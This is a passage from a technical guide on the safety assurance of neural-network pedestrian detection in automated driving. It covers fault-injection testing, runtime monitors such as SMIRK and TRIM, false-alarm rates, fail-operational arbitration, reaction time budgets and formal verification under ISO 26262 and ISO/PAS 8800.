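Suppose the accelerator has a failure rate of 100 FIT (failures per billion operating hours), and 5% of its faults cause dangerous silent corruption. Without a safety mechanism, the dangerous rate is 5 FIT and the single-point fault metric is 95%, which is enough for ASIL B but not for C or D. A mechanism that catches 90% of the dangerous faults reduces their rate to 0.5 FIT and raises the metric to 99.5%, which meets the ASIL D target.

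A safety mechanism counts toward this metric only if it works within the fault tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if nothing intervenes. In the example, the car has only about eight images, or 0.4 seconds, in which it can still stop for a person. A test that checks for defective multipliers once an hour therefore adds nothing to the metric.

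The metric is a ratio, so it does not limit the absolute risk. An accelerator with 10,000 FIT and the same 99.5% would have 50 FIT of uncontrolled dangerous faults. Part 5 therefore sets a separate requirement for the absolute rate. It also has a metric for latent faults, such as a broken comparison circuit that nobody notices until a second fault occurs.

### Designing a fault-injection campaign

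The 5% in the example is the hardest number to obtain. Teams estimate it by fault injection, deliberately introducing faults and recording what happens.

The fault model has to match the hardware. Skoglund and colleagues describe the simplest choices: a bit flip for a transient fault, and a bit stuck at 0 or 1 for a permanent one. If error-correcting memory already repairs single flips, injecting them into the weights doesn't test the faults that remain. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, single flips in calculated values made up less than 40% of the bit-flip errors, which is another reason not to rely on them. Their results suggest choosing first the defective part of the GPU and then the kind of error, including zeros and regularly spaced errors, in the proportions found for that part.

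Engineers can inject faults at several levels, and the more realistic levels take longer. Tung and colleagues injected faults into individual logic gates, which took more than three million simulator hours. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) also simulated its hardware, an accelerator for satellites, with 100,000 injections per scenario. This was feasible only with small network layers. Injecting faults into processor registers is faster, and the tests can include the whole driving system. *FaultGene* (2026) uses two existing tools, LLFI for processors and NVBitFI for GPUs, to flip register bits while real computing hardware drives a simulated car. Changing numbers directly in the trained model is the fastest method but the furthest from the circuit. A practical compromise is to measure error patterns on small programs at gate level and then inject them into the complete network in software.

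Results from one chip may not apply to another. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) warns that fault rates from reprogrammable chips do not carry over directly to packaged accelerators. Fault-injection tools can also become outdated. NVBitFI did not support the newer GPU driver used in the Hopper experiment with 8-bit checksums, so the researchers wrote a replacement and confirmed that it changed the intended register.

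The workload should be the final model, in its final number format, running on scenes in which a fault could matter. In the example, these are image sequences with people and objects in the path at distances up to 30 metres. They should include people whom the network barely detects, because a small error can remove them from the list of detections.

A dangerous output should be defined from the safety requirement. In the example, an injection counts as dangerous if the detector sends a valid list in which an object is missing from the path or reported as too far away, when the fault-free run reported it correctly. Comparing with the fault-free run separates hardware effects from the network's own mistakes. The team should count false objects separately because they concern the safety goal against unjustified braking. Crashes and detected errors also need their own categories.

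The number of injections follows from the precision that the team needs. For an expected rate *p*, a margin *e* and 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² · p · (1 − p) / e²

Estimating a rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes 1.96² · 0.05 · 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 injections. If nine of them are dangerous and escape the safety mechanism, the estimated uncontrolled share is 0.5%, but the true value could plausibly be between 0.2% and 0.9%. The metric would then be between 99.1% and 99.8%, and the lower end barely meets the ASIL D target.

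The formula assumes that the injections are independent and that the sample represents all faults in proportion to their failure rates. In their correction tests, Geissler and colleagues applied each of 500 weight-fault configurations to 1,000 images, which gave half a million results but only 500 independent samples of weight faults. In these tests, flipping only sign and exponent bits made error rates about four times as high as flipping any of the 32 bits. Tung and colleagues excluded possible fault locations that a test program could not reach. For one program, this reduced the number of locations from 6,925 to 1,507. If 5% of the remaining faults were dangerous, they would make up only 1.1% of the original set. An assessor should therefore ask which faults the quoted percentage refers to.

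### Whether masking makes these mechanisms unnecessary

There is good evidence that neural networks mask most hardware faults. In Geissler and colleagues' experiments, about 98% of single random bit flips left the classification unchanged. *Not All Errors Are Equal* describes transformer layers that correct errors from earlier layers. This masking is a reason to doubt that extra mechanisms are worth their overhead.

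Zhao and colleagues tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a driving simulator. With two randomly chosen bits flipped in its network, the car followed too closely in 0.5% of runs and never had an accident. It left its lane in 1% of runs, the same as without a fault.

For ASIL D, however, masking 98% of faults is not enough. If the remaining 2% of the accelerator's faults were dangerous, the metric would be 98%, below the 99% target. Masking can reduce the coverage that a mechanism has to provide, but a team has to measure the masking before relying on it.

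The amount of masking also differs between models. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) flipped bits in the weights of three vision transformers and found that accuracy dropped more abruptly in Swin than in ViT and DeiT. The experiment excluded the highest exponent bit, where flips caused nearly all the damage from weight faults in Geissler and colleagues' classifiers. Its accuracy figures therefore probably understate the effect of random flips in unprotected 32-bit weights.

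The effect of a fault also depends on where and when it occurs. When Zhao and colleagues searched for the most harmful pairs of bits, flipping them at random times caused dangerously close following in 31% of runs. Flipping them when the traffic situation was already critical raised this to 42%. Such pairs are rare among the more than 53 billion possible ones, so the result for randomly chosen bits is a better guide to the average rate of dangerous hardware faults. The search is more useful for deciding which weights need extra protection and for judging what an attacker could do.

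Retraining can change which hardware errors the network masks without changing its measured accuracy. Suppose the old network gave a distant pedestrian a score of 0.9 and the new one gives 0.55, with a detection threshold of 0.5. Both networks detect the pedestrian, but an error that lowers the score by 0.1 makes only the new one miss them. A new number format also changes which errors are possible. After retraining, the team can reuse the hardware's failure rates and gate-level error patterns, but it has to repeat the injection tests on the new model. Running 1,825 injections on eight images each, at 25 ms per image, takes about six minutes on one accelerator if the injection tool does not slow the network down.

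## Detecting wrong outputs and reacting in time

A network can miss a pedestrian even if every circuit works and the software runs the exact weights the developers released. Such functional insufficiencies can come from the gaps in training data that Salay and Czarnecki describe. Suppose post-processing discards every box that scores below 0.5, and the box around a child half hidden behind a van scores 0.45. The hardware computed that score correctly, so a second run on another processor gives the same result, and checksums and range supervision raise no alarm.

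Runtime monitors are programs that check the network's output while the car is driving. They have no perfect pedestrian detector to compare that output with, so they use indirect evidence.

### What each monitor uses as evidence

| Evidence | Algorithm in brief | What it misses | What it shares with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical plausibility | Test each object against fixed rules for size, position and speed | A person who is not in the object list | The object list and the camera's calibration |
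| Consistency over time | Predict where each known object will appear next, and raise an alarm if it is absent | A person whom the network never detected | The object list and the same poor view in every image |
| Agreement between sensors | Match the camera's objects with the lidar's and report those that only one sensor found | A person whom neither sensor found | Weather, clock and mounting angles |
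| Confidence | Raise an alarm if scores are low or vary between repeated runs | Confident errors, and people without a box | Weights and training data |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Measure how far the image, or its features, lies from the training data | Familiar scenes that the network gets wrong | The camera, and often the training images |
| Activation patterns | Compare values inside the network with recorded ones, or train a classifier on them | Errors that produce ordinary activations | The network's own features |

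**Consistency over time.** A tracker, which follows objects from image to image, normally keeps an object for a while after the detector loses it. If it drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, isolated misses do no harm, so the monitor mainly has to catch long runs of misses.

**Agreement between sensors.** In the urban driving example, the arbiter already treats the path as occupied if either the camera or the lidar finds something there. An alarm that triggers when the two disagree is still useful for finding a failing sensor. If the lidar reports 40 obstacles in a minute and the camera confirms only five, the camera lens may be dirty. The matching needs some tolerance because the two sensors measure at different moments, and a cyclist crossing at 5 m/s moves half a metre in 100 ms.

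**Confidence.** Mohseni and colleagues warn that neural networks' confidence scores tend to be too high. One remedy is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with different neurons switched off at random and measures how much the results vary. They cite an implementation that needs 128 runs per image. At 25 ms per run, each image would take 3.2 seconds in the driving example.

An object detector's confidence can also be a poor guide to whether it has missed an object. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested a monitor that treated a lidar detector's highest score in each frame as a sign that it had found everything. Monitor studies usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that a monitor ranks a random wrong frame as more suspicious than a random correct one. This monitor's AUROC was 0.436, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably because frames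 with a missed object tend to contain more objects and so have a higher top score.

A simple out-of-distribution detection method stores the features of many training images and measures how far a new image is from its fifth-nearest neighbour. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested this and two related methods on ordinary photographs in which a detector had missed people. The methods' AUROC was between 0.525 and 0.543, barely better than guessing. A detector can miss people even in familiar scenes, such as someone at the back of a crowded pavement in daylight.

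*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes two ways to monitor a network's neuron activations. One records each neuron's minimum and maximum over the training data. The other records which neurons are on or off for each training image and stores the combinations in a compact decision diagram. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) applied an on-off monitor to a traffic-sign classifier. The monitor gave no warning 95.42% of the time, and 54.54% of its warnings were for images the classifier had misclassified. That share depends on the classifier's error rate, so it would be much lower for a network that rarely makes mistakes.

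### SMIRK, a published safety case with a monitor

In 2019, Borg, Englund and colleagues, in *Safely Entering the Deep*, reviewed the research and held workshops with the Swedish vehicle industry. They recommended safety cages, which are monitors that reject inputs the network cannot be trusted with, and tests in simulation. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, then published a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. It works as follows:

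- The radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds.
- A detection network, YOLOv5s, checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
- An autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training data.
- A rule engine rejects impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
- If all checks pass, the car brakes with full force.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, less accurately when the image is unlike those it was trained on. SMIRK's autoencoder compresses the image by 96.66% and raises an alarm if the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004. It is active only for objects at least 10 metres away, because at closer range it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians.

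In SMIRK, an alarm from the monitor cancels the braking. The monitor is meant to prevent "ghost braking" for objects such as traffic cones, which the team considered very hard for a driver to counteract. Once the monitor rejects an object, that object stays rejected, whatever later images show.

The team generated images from 4,928 simulated scenarios with eight pedestrian figures and 100 scenarios with simple shapes. It used different figures for training, internal tests and final verification, and engineers who had not developed the model carried out the verification. The results within 80 metres were:

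| Data | Errors | Network alone | Network with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | False detections | 444 | 13 |
| Internal tests | Missed pedestrians | 173 | 193 |
| Verification | False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Verification | Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

On the verification data, the monitor removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 missed pedestrians. Of the added misses, 2,546 involved the male figure, a construction worker in this dataset. The network had detected him, but the autoencoder rejected the images, presumably because his clothing differed from that of the figures in the training data. The internal tests used other figures and showed hardly any sign of this problem.

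Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but this is questionable for one of them. Under that requirement, in 99% of sequences of five images, the system must not miss a pedestrian more than once. This allows violations in 1% of sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. With the monitor, the measured share was 2.3%, which is within the table's limit but above the requirement's.

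To test the whole system, the team chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations, so that every pair of parameter values occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which barely slowed down. In the other, the car braked from 11 to about 3 m/s before the impact. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with simple shapes. The median inference time was 22.0 ms and the maximum was 51.6 ms.

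Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample, braking in all of them would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%. The scenarios also covered only clear daylight on a rural road with one pedestrian and no other traffic. SMIRK is more useful as a template for documenting a monitor than as evidence that such monitors work on real streets.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Newer monitors are trained directly on the detector's mistakes. Developers run the trained detector on labelled images, mark each image in which it missed an object, and train a small classifier to predict these marks from the detector's internal activations.

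TRIM applies this method to short sequences of lidar frames. For each frame, it summarises the activations with five statistics per channel, such as the mean and the maximum, and a small network then examines four frames together. Yatbaz and colleagues tested it on nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving. They counted a frame as wrong if the detector missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide, which happened in 15% of frames. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. The best version had these error rates:

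| Wrong frames detected | Correct frames with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At all of these settings, alarms are so frequent that a car braking at each one would hardly move. Yatbaz and colleagues propose TRIM as a supervisory signal that needs little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

Camera monitors achieve somewhat better results. The monitor in *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) combines activations from several layers, with reported AUROC values from 0.72 to 0.91 on the driving datasets KITTI and BDD100K. It missed between 3% and 21% of wrong frames, depending on the test configuration. The 3% comes from the configuration with the lowest AUROC, which suggests that the monitor raised many false alarms there, but the paper does not report the false-alarm rate. In one configuration, the monitor missed 21% of wrong frames,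 while an older monitor that used only the last layer missed 6% despite having a lower AUROC. A team should therefore compare monitors at the threshold it plans to use.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the detector's features with those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision network, which raised the AUROC to 0.929. They set the threshold to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found every person. Among the images that the monitor accepted, the share of people found rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. In rain, snow and fog, it rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. In their conclusion, they claimed 85% for unfamiliar kinds of images too, but their results for these average 34.2%. Running DINO as a second large network also adds computing time, and they did not measure the delay.

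*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that checks the driving conditions instead of the network's activations. The monitor learns readable rules that link weather, street type, time of day and image contrast to the detector's errors. In the paper's benchmark, it increased safety more than other monitors while keeping the system available. Engineers can use such rules to decide where the function may operate, but not to detect that the network has missed a particular child on a clear day.

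Most of these studies count single frames. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts false-alarm events per minute of driving, which is closer to what passengers would notice. With one false alarm every two minutes, its monitor detected between 34% and 54% of the episodes in which a learned planner's path led to a collision. With one every 30 seconds, it detected between 71% and 84%. The validation data covered only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour.

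### What a false-alarm rate of 1% means

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision-based aircraft landing, evaluates monitors by three measures. Safety gain is the share of dangerous images that the monitor rejects, residual hazard is the share of dangerous images that it accepts, and availability cost is the share of safe images that it rejects.

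Suppose a monitor has a safety gain of 95%, a residual hazard of 5% and an availability cost of 1%, and the network is wrong in one frame in 10,000. In a million frames:

- 100 frames are wrong, and the monitor raises an alarm for 95 of them.
- 999,900 frames are correct, and the monitor raises an alarm for 9,999 of them.
- The share of alarms that are right is 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%.

With a camera taking 30 images a second, the monitor raises a false alarm about every 3.3 seconds. For half of the alarms to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 correct frames. Published test sets can hide this problem because they contain so many errors. In the nuScenes frames that Yatbaz and colleagues used, 94% of the same monitor's alarms would be right.

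A common way to limit reactions to false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row. The table shows how often the car would still react to false alarms in two cases. In the first, alarms in different frames are independent. In the second, a false alarm has an 80% chance of recurring in the next frame because the same reflection or poster is still in view.

| Alarms required in a row | Time between false reactions, independent alarms | Time between false reactions, recurring alarms | Chance that every frame of an equally long error raises an alarm |
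|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 seconds | 17 seconds | 95% |
| 2 | 5.6 minutes | 21 seconds | 90% |
| 3 | 9 hours | 26 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 11 years | 41 seconds | 77% |

If false alarms were independent from one image to the next, requiring five alarms in a row would almost eliminate false reactions, but consecutive images are far too similar for that. The team has to measure how long false alarms last in recorded driving. The values in the detection column also rely on the independence assumption.

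A less strict rule requires three alarms in any five frames, so a single missed alarm does not restart the count as it would under the stricter rule. If alarms were independent, this rule would detect 99.9% of errors that last five frames and cause a false reaction about every hour and a half.

### Choosing a reaction

Monitors such as TRIM report that the detector has probably missed something, but not where. The car can't steer around an object whose position it doesn't know, so only more general reactions are possible.

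| Reaction | Suitable case | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the frame | One damaged or unreadable image | The next image may be no better |
| Switch to another channel | A blocked lens or a failed computer | The other channel may have the same problem |
| Slow down | Frequent but unreliable alarms, poor visibility | Other drivers may overtake or follow too closely |
| Stop | No reliable information about the path | A collision from behind, or a dangerous stopping place |
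| Hand over to the driver | A lasting problem and a driver who is ready | The driver reacts too late |

SMIRK's results suggest a rule for discarding frames. In the driving example, an alarm may cancel a report that the path is free, but it must never delete an object the network has found. An alarm caused by a worker's unusual clothing would then lead to needless braking instead of a collision.

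Slowing down is a useful response to unreliable alarms because it does little harm when the alarm is false. With the braking figures used earlier, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the stopping distance from about 24 to 10 metres. This form of graceful degradation also gives the detector more images of each person before the car reaches them.

Stopping can be hazardous on a level crossing, in a motorway lane, just beyond a blind bend or in the path of an ambulance. The car may also be unable to judge whether a place is safe, because its perception has failed. The planner should therefore choose a stopping place while everything still works, and update it continuously. If the car has to clear a crossing with only the lidar check available, it could creep forward at 10 km/h, a speed from which it can stop within 2 metres.

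Handing over to the driver takes too long when the network has missed a pedestrian. If the driver needs ten seconds to look up and understand the situation, a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres in that time. A handover suits problems that build up slowly, such as thickening fog, but the car must still drive safely until the driver has taken over. A Level 4 system cannot rely on a handover. *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs* (Schorn, 2021) explains that such a system must bring the car to a minimal risk condition by itself, meaning a state with a reduced risk of a crash.

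### Fail-operational designs and arbitration

A fail-safe system switches off after a fault. A fail-operational system keeps working long enough to hand over or bring the car to a suitable place. Schorn argues that a car needs to tolerate only single faults because it can reach a safe state more quickly than an aircraft can. Three of the designs he reviews show the main options:

- **Triple modular redundancy** runs three channels and takes the majority result. It tolerates one faulty channel but needs three computers.
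- **One-out-of-two with diagnostics** (1oo2D) uses two channels that check themselves. If one detects its own fault, the other takes over.
- **A hybrid design** combines a full control system with a simpler limp-home system.

All three work well if a computer crashes or loses power, but they don't solve the problem of the child behind the van. The self-checks of a 1oo2D channel find no fault in a network that runs correctly but misses the child, and a majority vote can overrule the only channel that detected the child. Designers therefore have to combine fail-operational hardware with different sensors and with monitors that assess the perception itself.

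The driving example could use a hybrid design. The main computer runs the detector, the arbiter and the planner. A second computer has its own power supply, runs the lidar check and can steer and brake. In every cycle, the main computer sends the second computer a short path to a suitable stopping place. If the main computer fails, the second one follows the last path it received and brakes earlier if the lidar finds an obstacle. The stored path needs an expiry time, because other road users will soon have moved.

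Switching to the backup also takes time. Schorn built a laboratory demonstrator from existing control units, injected faults and measured how long the switch took. He judged the delay acceptable for real use. A team has to repeat this measurement on its own hardware under full load, injecting each fault at the worst moment in the schedule.

An arbiter that chooses between channels needs rules for when they disagree. For speed, it can always take the lower of the two requests. Steering has no equivalent cautious choice, because averaging "left" and "right" could take the car straight into an obstacle. The design therefore has to specify which channel has priority and when it loses that priority. After a switch to the backup channel, the design should also keep the car on that channel until the main one has worked without error for a fixed time. Otherwise, an intermittent fault could make the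 car alternate between two paths.

The arbiter can fail too, and its failures need different countermeasures:

- If it stops sending messages, the brake controller notices the silence with its own timer and brakes.
- If it repeats an old "free", the frame counter and exposure time reveal the repetition.
- If it sends fresh messages with a wrong "free", these checks all pass. The brake controller can catch part of this error by receiving the lidar distance directly and braking if an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance.
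- If it wrongly reports "occupied", the car brakes needlessly. A second arbiter would not prevent this if the brake controller obeys the more cautious of the two.

If every monitor needed its own monitor, the chain would never end. In this design, the chain ends at the brake controller, whose final check is simple enough for engineers to specify and test completely. A monitor that has failed silently is also dangerous, because it looks the same as a working monitor that has found no fault. At start-up, the software should feed each monitor a recorded bad input and confirm that the alarm reaches the brake controller.

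### The time budget

The alarm has to lead to a reaction before it is too late. Assume a fault tolerant time interval of 500 ms. Strictly, ISO 26262 defines this interval for malfunctions, but the same reasoning works for a missed pedestrian. Here it ends when the car passes the last point from which full braking still avoids the collision. The budget also assumes 30 images a second, five alarms in a row and brakes that respond within 150 ms:

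167 ms for five frames + 50 ms for processing + 150 ms for the reaction = 367 ms

This leaves 133 ms to spare. The five frames count as five full intervals of 33 ms because the error may begin just after the camera has taken an image. Small changes to the design can use up the margin:

| Design | Frames | Processing | Reaction | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 167 ms | 50 ms | 150 ms | 367 ms | 133 ms to spare |
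| 20 images a second, as in the driving example | 250 ms | 50 ms | 150 ms | 450 ms | 50 ms to spare |
| Brakes that need 300 ms, as in the driving example | 167 ms | 50 ms | 300 ms | 517 ms | 17 ms too late |
| The same slower brakes, but only three alarms required | 100 ms | 50 ms | 300 ms | 450 ms | 50 ms to spare |
| Monitor checks only every third image | 500 ms | 50 ms | 150 ms | 700 ms | 200 ms too late |

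The last row matters for monitors with a large second network, for which Zimmermann and colleagues suggest skipping frames to save computing time. The processing time must be a worst-case figure. SMIRK's median inference time was 22.0 ms, well within 50 ms, but its slowest inference took 51.6 ms, not counting the other steps.

The budget also assumes that the monitor raises an alarm in each of the first five frames, which happens in only 77% of cases even if alarms are independent. The spare 133 ms leave room for four more frames. The chance of five consecutive alarms somewhere within these nine frames is:

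0.95⁵ · (1 + 4 · 0.05) = 93%

The reaction comes too late in 7% of cases, even though the monitor detects 95% of wrong frames. The team should therefore test the complete chain, from the first wrong image to the brakes' response, and count how often it meets the deadline.

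## Verifying the design and assembling the evidence

A test that runs from the first wrong image to the brakes needs finished software and hardware. Part 6 also requires engineers to verify the architectural design before building the units. They must show that the design can satisfy the software safety requirements at the required ASIL, is compatible with the target hardware, and follows the design rules.

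None of this follows from the network's accuracy. In the urban driving example, the arbiter ignores object lists that are more than 150 ms old. If the design lets logging software delay every list until it is 160 ms old, the arbiter ignores them all, even when the network detects every pedestrian. A design can also deliver every message on time while the network overlooks one person in five.

Engineers can verify the architecture separately from the network's accuracy by replacing the network with a stand-in that can send any object list the interface permits, such as an empty list, 64 objects or the same list twice. They check how the rest of the software responds to these lists, and use detection tests to measure how often the real network sends wrong lists.

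### The verification methods of Table 4

Summaries of Table 4 in the 2018 edition usually list eight methods, one more than Salay and Czarnecki counted in the first edition. The names below are paraphrases, so a team will need its own copy of the standard for the exact wording and the grading by ASIL. The assessment of each method is an engineering judgement.

| Method | Software around the network | The network itself |
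|---|---|---|
| Walk-through: the designer leads colleagues through the design | Finds unclear responsibilities and misunderstandings | Covers the inputs, outputs and layer diagram, but not what the network has learned |
| Inspection: reviewers check the design against a list and record defects | Finds missing limits, wrong units and requirements without a component | Same limit |
| Simulation of the design's behaviour | Shows how components respond to late, lost or contradictory messages | Shows the effects of its errors, but not their frequency |
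| Prototype | Shows whether the computer can carry the load | Gives its real run time and memory traffic |
| Formal verification | Proves stated properties for every state of a model | Proves narrow properties close to particular images |
| Control flow analysis | Finds paths that skip a check | Confirms the order of the layers, which is the same for every image |
| Data flow analysis | Finds unintended uses of data | Confirms which arrays each layer reads, but not what the numbers mean |
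| Scheduling analysis | Calculates worst-case finishing times | Works well, because the number of operations is fixed |

A network's run time depends on its layers and very little on its weights, so a prototype with random weights can reveal timing problems before training begins. The team has to test post-processing separately, because random weights may produce far more or far fewer bounding boxes than trained weights.

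Data flow analysis can follow the class scores through the design to check the rule that post-processing must ignore an object's class when it decides which boxes to keep. Control flow analysis might find a path through the start-up code where the arbiter publishes its status before the first lidar result arrives.

### What formal verification can prove

Model checking is a form of formal verification in which a tool searches the states that a model of the design can reach. If some sequence of events violates a stated property, the tool returns that sequence. For the arbiter, and ignoring delays, engineers might state two properties:

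- P1: always, if the lidar check reports an obstacle in the path, the status is not "free".
- P2: always, if a person is in the path, the status is not "free".

The tool can prove P1 even if the stand-in for the detector sends arbitrary lists, because the arbiter needs a clear result from both sources. P2 fails immediately. The tool returns a sequence in which the detector sends an empty list and the lidar misses a dark coat. The proof of P2 succeeds only with an added assumption:

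- A: always, if a person is in the path, the detector or the lidar check reports them.

No model checker can supply evidence for A, because A is a statement about streets and sensors. The exercise is still valuable, because the team learns from it exactly what its tests for joint misses have to support.

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter et al., 2021) applies model checking to a BMW system that has to keep driving after a failure. The system has a nominal and a fall-back channel, and state machines on the control units jointly determine which one drives. Each machine can be initialising, ready, active or passive, so ten machines would have about a million combined states, even before counting late messages. Schmid and colleagues argue that failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list each part's failures and trace their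 consequences, becomes impractical with so many states and paths.

One ASIL D goal required the logic to activate a working fall-back within 200 ms of a failure. BMW was already testing the system on roads, yet Schmid and colleagues report that model checking found failures that other analyses would have overlooked. To keep the search manageable, they restricted the combinations of failures to the scope of ISO 26262, divided the check into parts and limited the number of steps.

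A search with a step limit can miss errors that take a long time to appear. The frame counter in the driving example returns to 0 after 65,536 images, or about 55 minutes at 20 images a second. If the arbiter then rejects every new list as older than the last one, a search that covers only the first few seconds of driving will not find the error. The team should also start a search just before the counter returns to 0.

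*Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) describes a check of a vehicle's arbitration logic against all single and double failures of control units, communication and power supplies. It warns that simplifying the system into a model can leave out real failures or add ones that cannot occur. Two precautions are to put a known design error into the model and confirm that the tool finds it, and to replay the tool's failure sequences on the real control units.

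The BMW logic responds when a component reports a failure or stops sending messages. A network that fails to detect a pedestrian does neither, so a proof about the switch-over does not cover that error.

Engineers can also apply formal verification to the network, on a smaller scale. Suppose a neuron calculates max(0, 2a − b), where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its lowest possible output is 2 · 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, and its highest is 2 · 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. A tool that calculates such ranges through every layer may be able to prove that a pedestrian's score stays above the threshold however the pixels of a photograph change, as long as each changes only within a small limit. The calculated ranges tend to become wider than the real ones from layer to layer, so the proof can fail even if the network is right. A successful proof covers a vast number of images, but only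 near-copies of one photograph.

### How many methods remain usable

Salay and Czarnecki give an uninterpretable component a score of 26% for verification methods and 97% for testing methods. The gap reflects the difference between reading a network and running it. To illustrate the weighting, suppose a table highly recommends four methods, with a weight of 2 each, and recommends one, with a weight of 1. If the network rules out three of the highly recommended methods, the score is (2 + 1) / 9, or 33%.

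The formula can only count a method as usable or unusable. Testers can run requirements-based tests on a perception network, but only for the behavior that its partial specification covers. The 97% score holds only if the specification is complete, and it doesn't mean that the tests are 97% as effective as they are for ordinary code. The scores also don't count against the software around the network, which engineers can both specify and read.

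Salay and Czarnecki read the first edition of ISO 26262 as making every failure on the test set serious at any ASIL, because developers can eliminate all software errors on inputs they know. But networks usually fail some of their tests, so the team has to assess each failure. Salay and Czarnecki also propose examining why a test passed. A detector might report a person mainly because it has learned to associate zebra crossings with people. It would pass a test at a crossing but could miss the same person between parked cars.

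### From a stop-sign requirement to a test

Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for the architecture. According to Hawkins, the team must justify that the chosen AI technology can fulfil the AI safety requirements and must allocate these requirements to components. It must analyse the AI system's outputs and, where reasonably practicable, its architectural elements. It must also evaluate how differences between the development environment and the vehicle's computer could affect safety.

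The most demanding requirement is to argue that the chosen measures are effective. In the driving example, the team needs evidence that the lidar check compensates for missed pedestrians. It could collect 400 scenes in which the detector missed a person and count how often the lidar check found that person. If the check succeeded in 392 scenes, the team would have measured its benefit but would still need to explain the other eight.

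Hawkins' stop-sign detector provides a chain of evidence to follow:

- **Vehicle requirements.** The detector must find stop signs in 95% of frames and stay within the limits on position error and false detections.
- **Machine-learning requirements.** The mean average precision for stop signs must be at least 0.90, and it must stay there across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage to the sign.
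- **Data requirements.** The images must suit the vehicle's camera and British roads, contain equally many examples of each sign, and represent every viable combination of the conditions.
- **Model selection.** The developers train many candidate models, keep those that meet the machine-learning requirements on internal test data, and select the best trade-off between missed and false signs.
- **Verification.** People who did not develop the model create a separate dataset that emphasises extreme and difficult conditions. The selected model keeps the required precision up to a haze level of 0.5.

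Each step refers to the one before it, so a reviewer can trace the haze test back to the number of signs the car may miss, and can find any weak steps.

One of them is the amount of data. The listed conditions have 4 · 4 · 4 · 3 · 3 · 3 = 1,728 combinations, so one image of each combination for each of the 43 sign classes would require 74,304 images. The dataset has about 52,000. Some combinations may not be possible, such as strong glare in dense fog, but the team needs to list the ones it excluded. It also needs to justify the synthetic images that fill gaps, since a filter that imitates fog may not reproduce real fog's effect on the camera.

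The composite metric is a more serious weakness. Recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports, and precision is the share of reported signs that are real. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the detection threshold changes, and mean average precision averages this over classes. Suppose a detector makes no false detections until it has found 90% of the stop signs, and cannot find the rest at any threshold. Its average precision is:

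1.0 · 0.9 = 0.90

The detector meets the machine-learning requirement but misses 10% of the signs, twice what the vehicle requirement allows. The car also uses a single threshold, so the detector's actual recall may be lower than at the best point on the curve.

Position errors can go unnoticed in the same way. The metric counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true box by enough, often half. Suppose a sign 0.75 metres wide appears 10 pixels wide at 75 metres, and the software calculates distance from width. A box 9 pixels wide but otherwise correct overlaps the true box by 90%. It counts as a correct detection, but the software places the sign at 83 metres. Hawkins recognises that the team must justify the 0.90 threshold by calculating distances from the video images. It would be safer to report, separately for each condition, recall at the deployed threshold, false detections, position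 error in metres and the longest run of misses.

Hawkins wants the detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, but he gives no human result to compare with the haze result and does not convert a haze level of 0.5 into a visibility distance. Without that conversion, the planner cannot determine when the fog is too dense. If the detector proves inadequate, Hawkins suggests renegotiating the vehicle-level requirements, for example by permitting operation only up to a certain level of fog.

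The whole chain depends on other work to cover random hardware faults and systematic faults in the computing platform. This division is reasonable, but the safety case needs to cite a named document at that point. Otherwise, the perception and platform teams may each assume that the other has tested the network's timing.

### An evidence table for the driving example

The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example assurance argument that gives extra justification for individual assumptions, inferences and pieces of evidence. For the driving example, a table is a practical start. The team should complete the last two columns before testing so that it cannot adjust the criteria to fit the results. The figures below are illustrative.

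| Claim | Evidence | Pass criterion | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation: the detector cannot change the arbiter's data | Deliberate writes to the arbiter's memory from post-processing and from accelerator jobs | The hardware blocks every write | One write succeeds |
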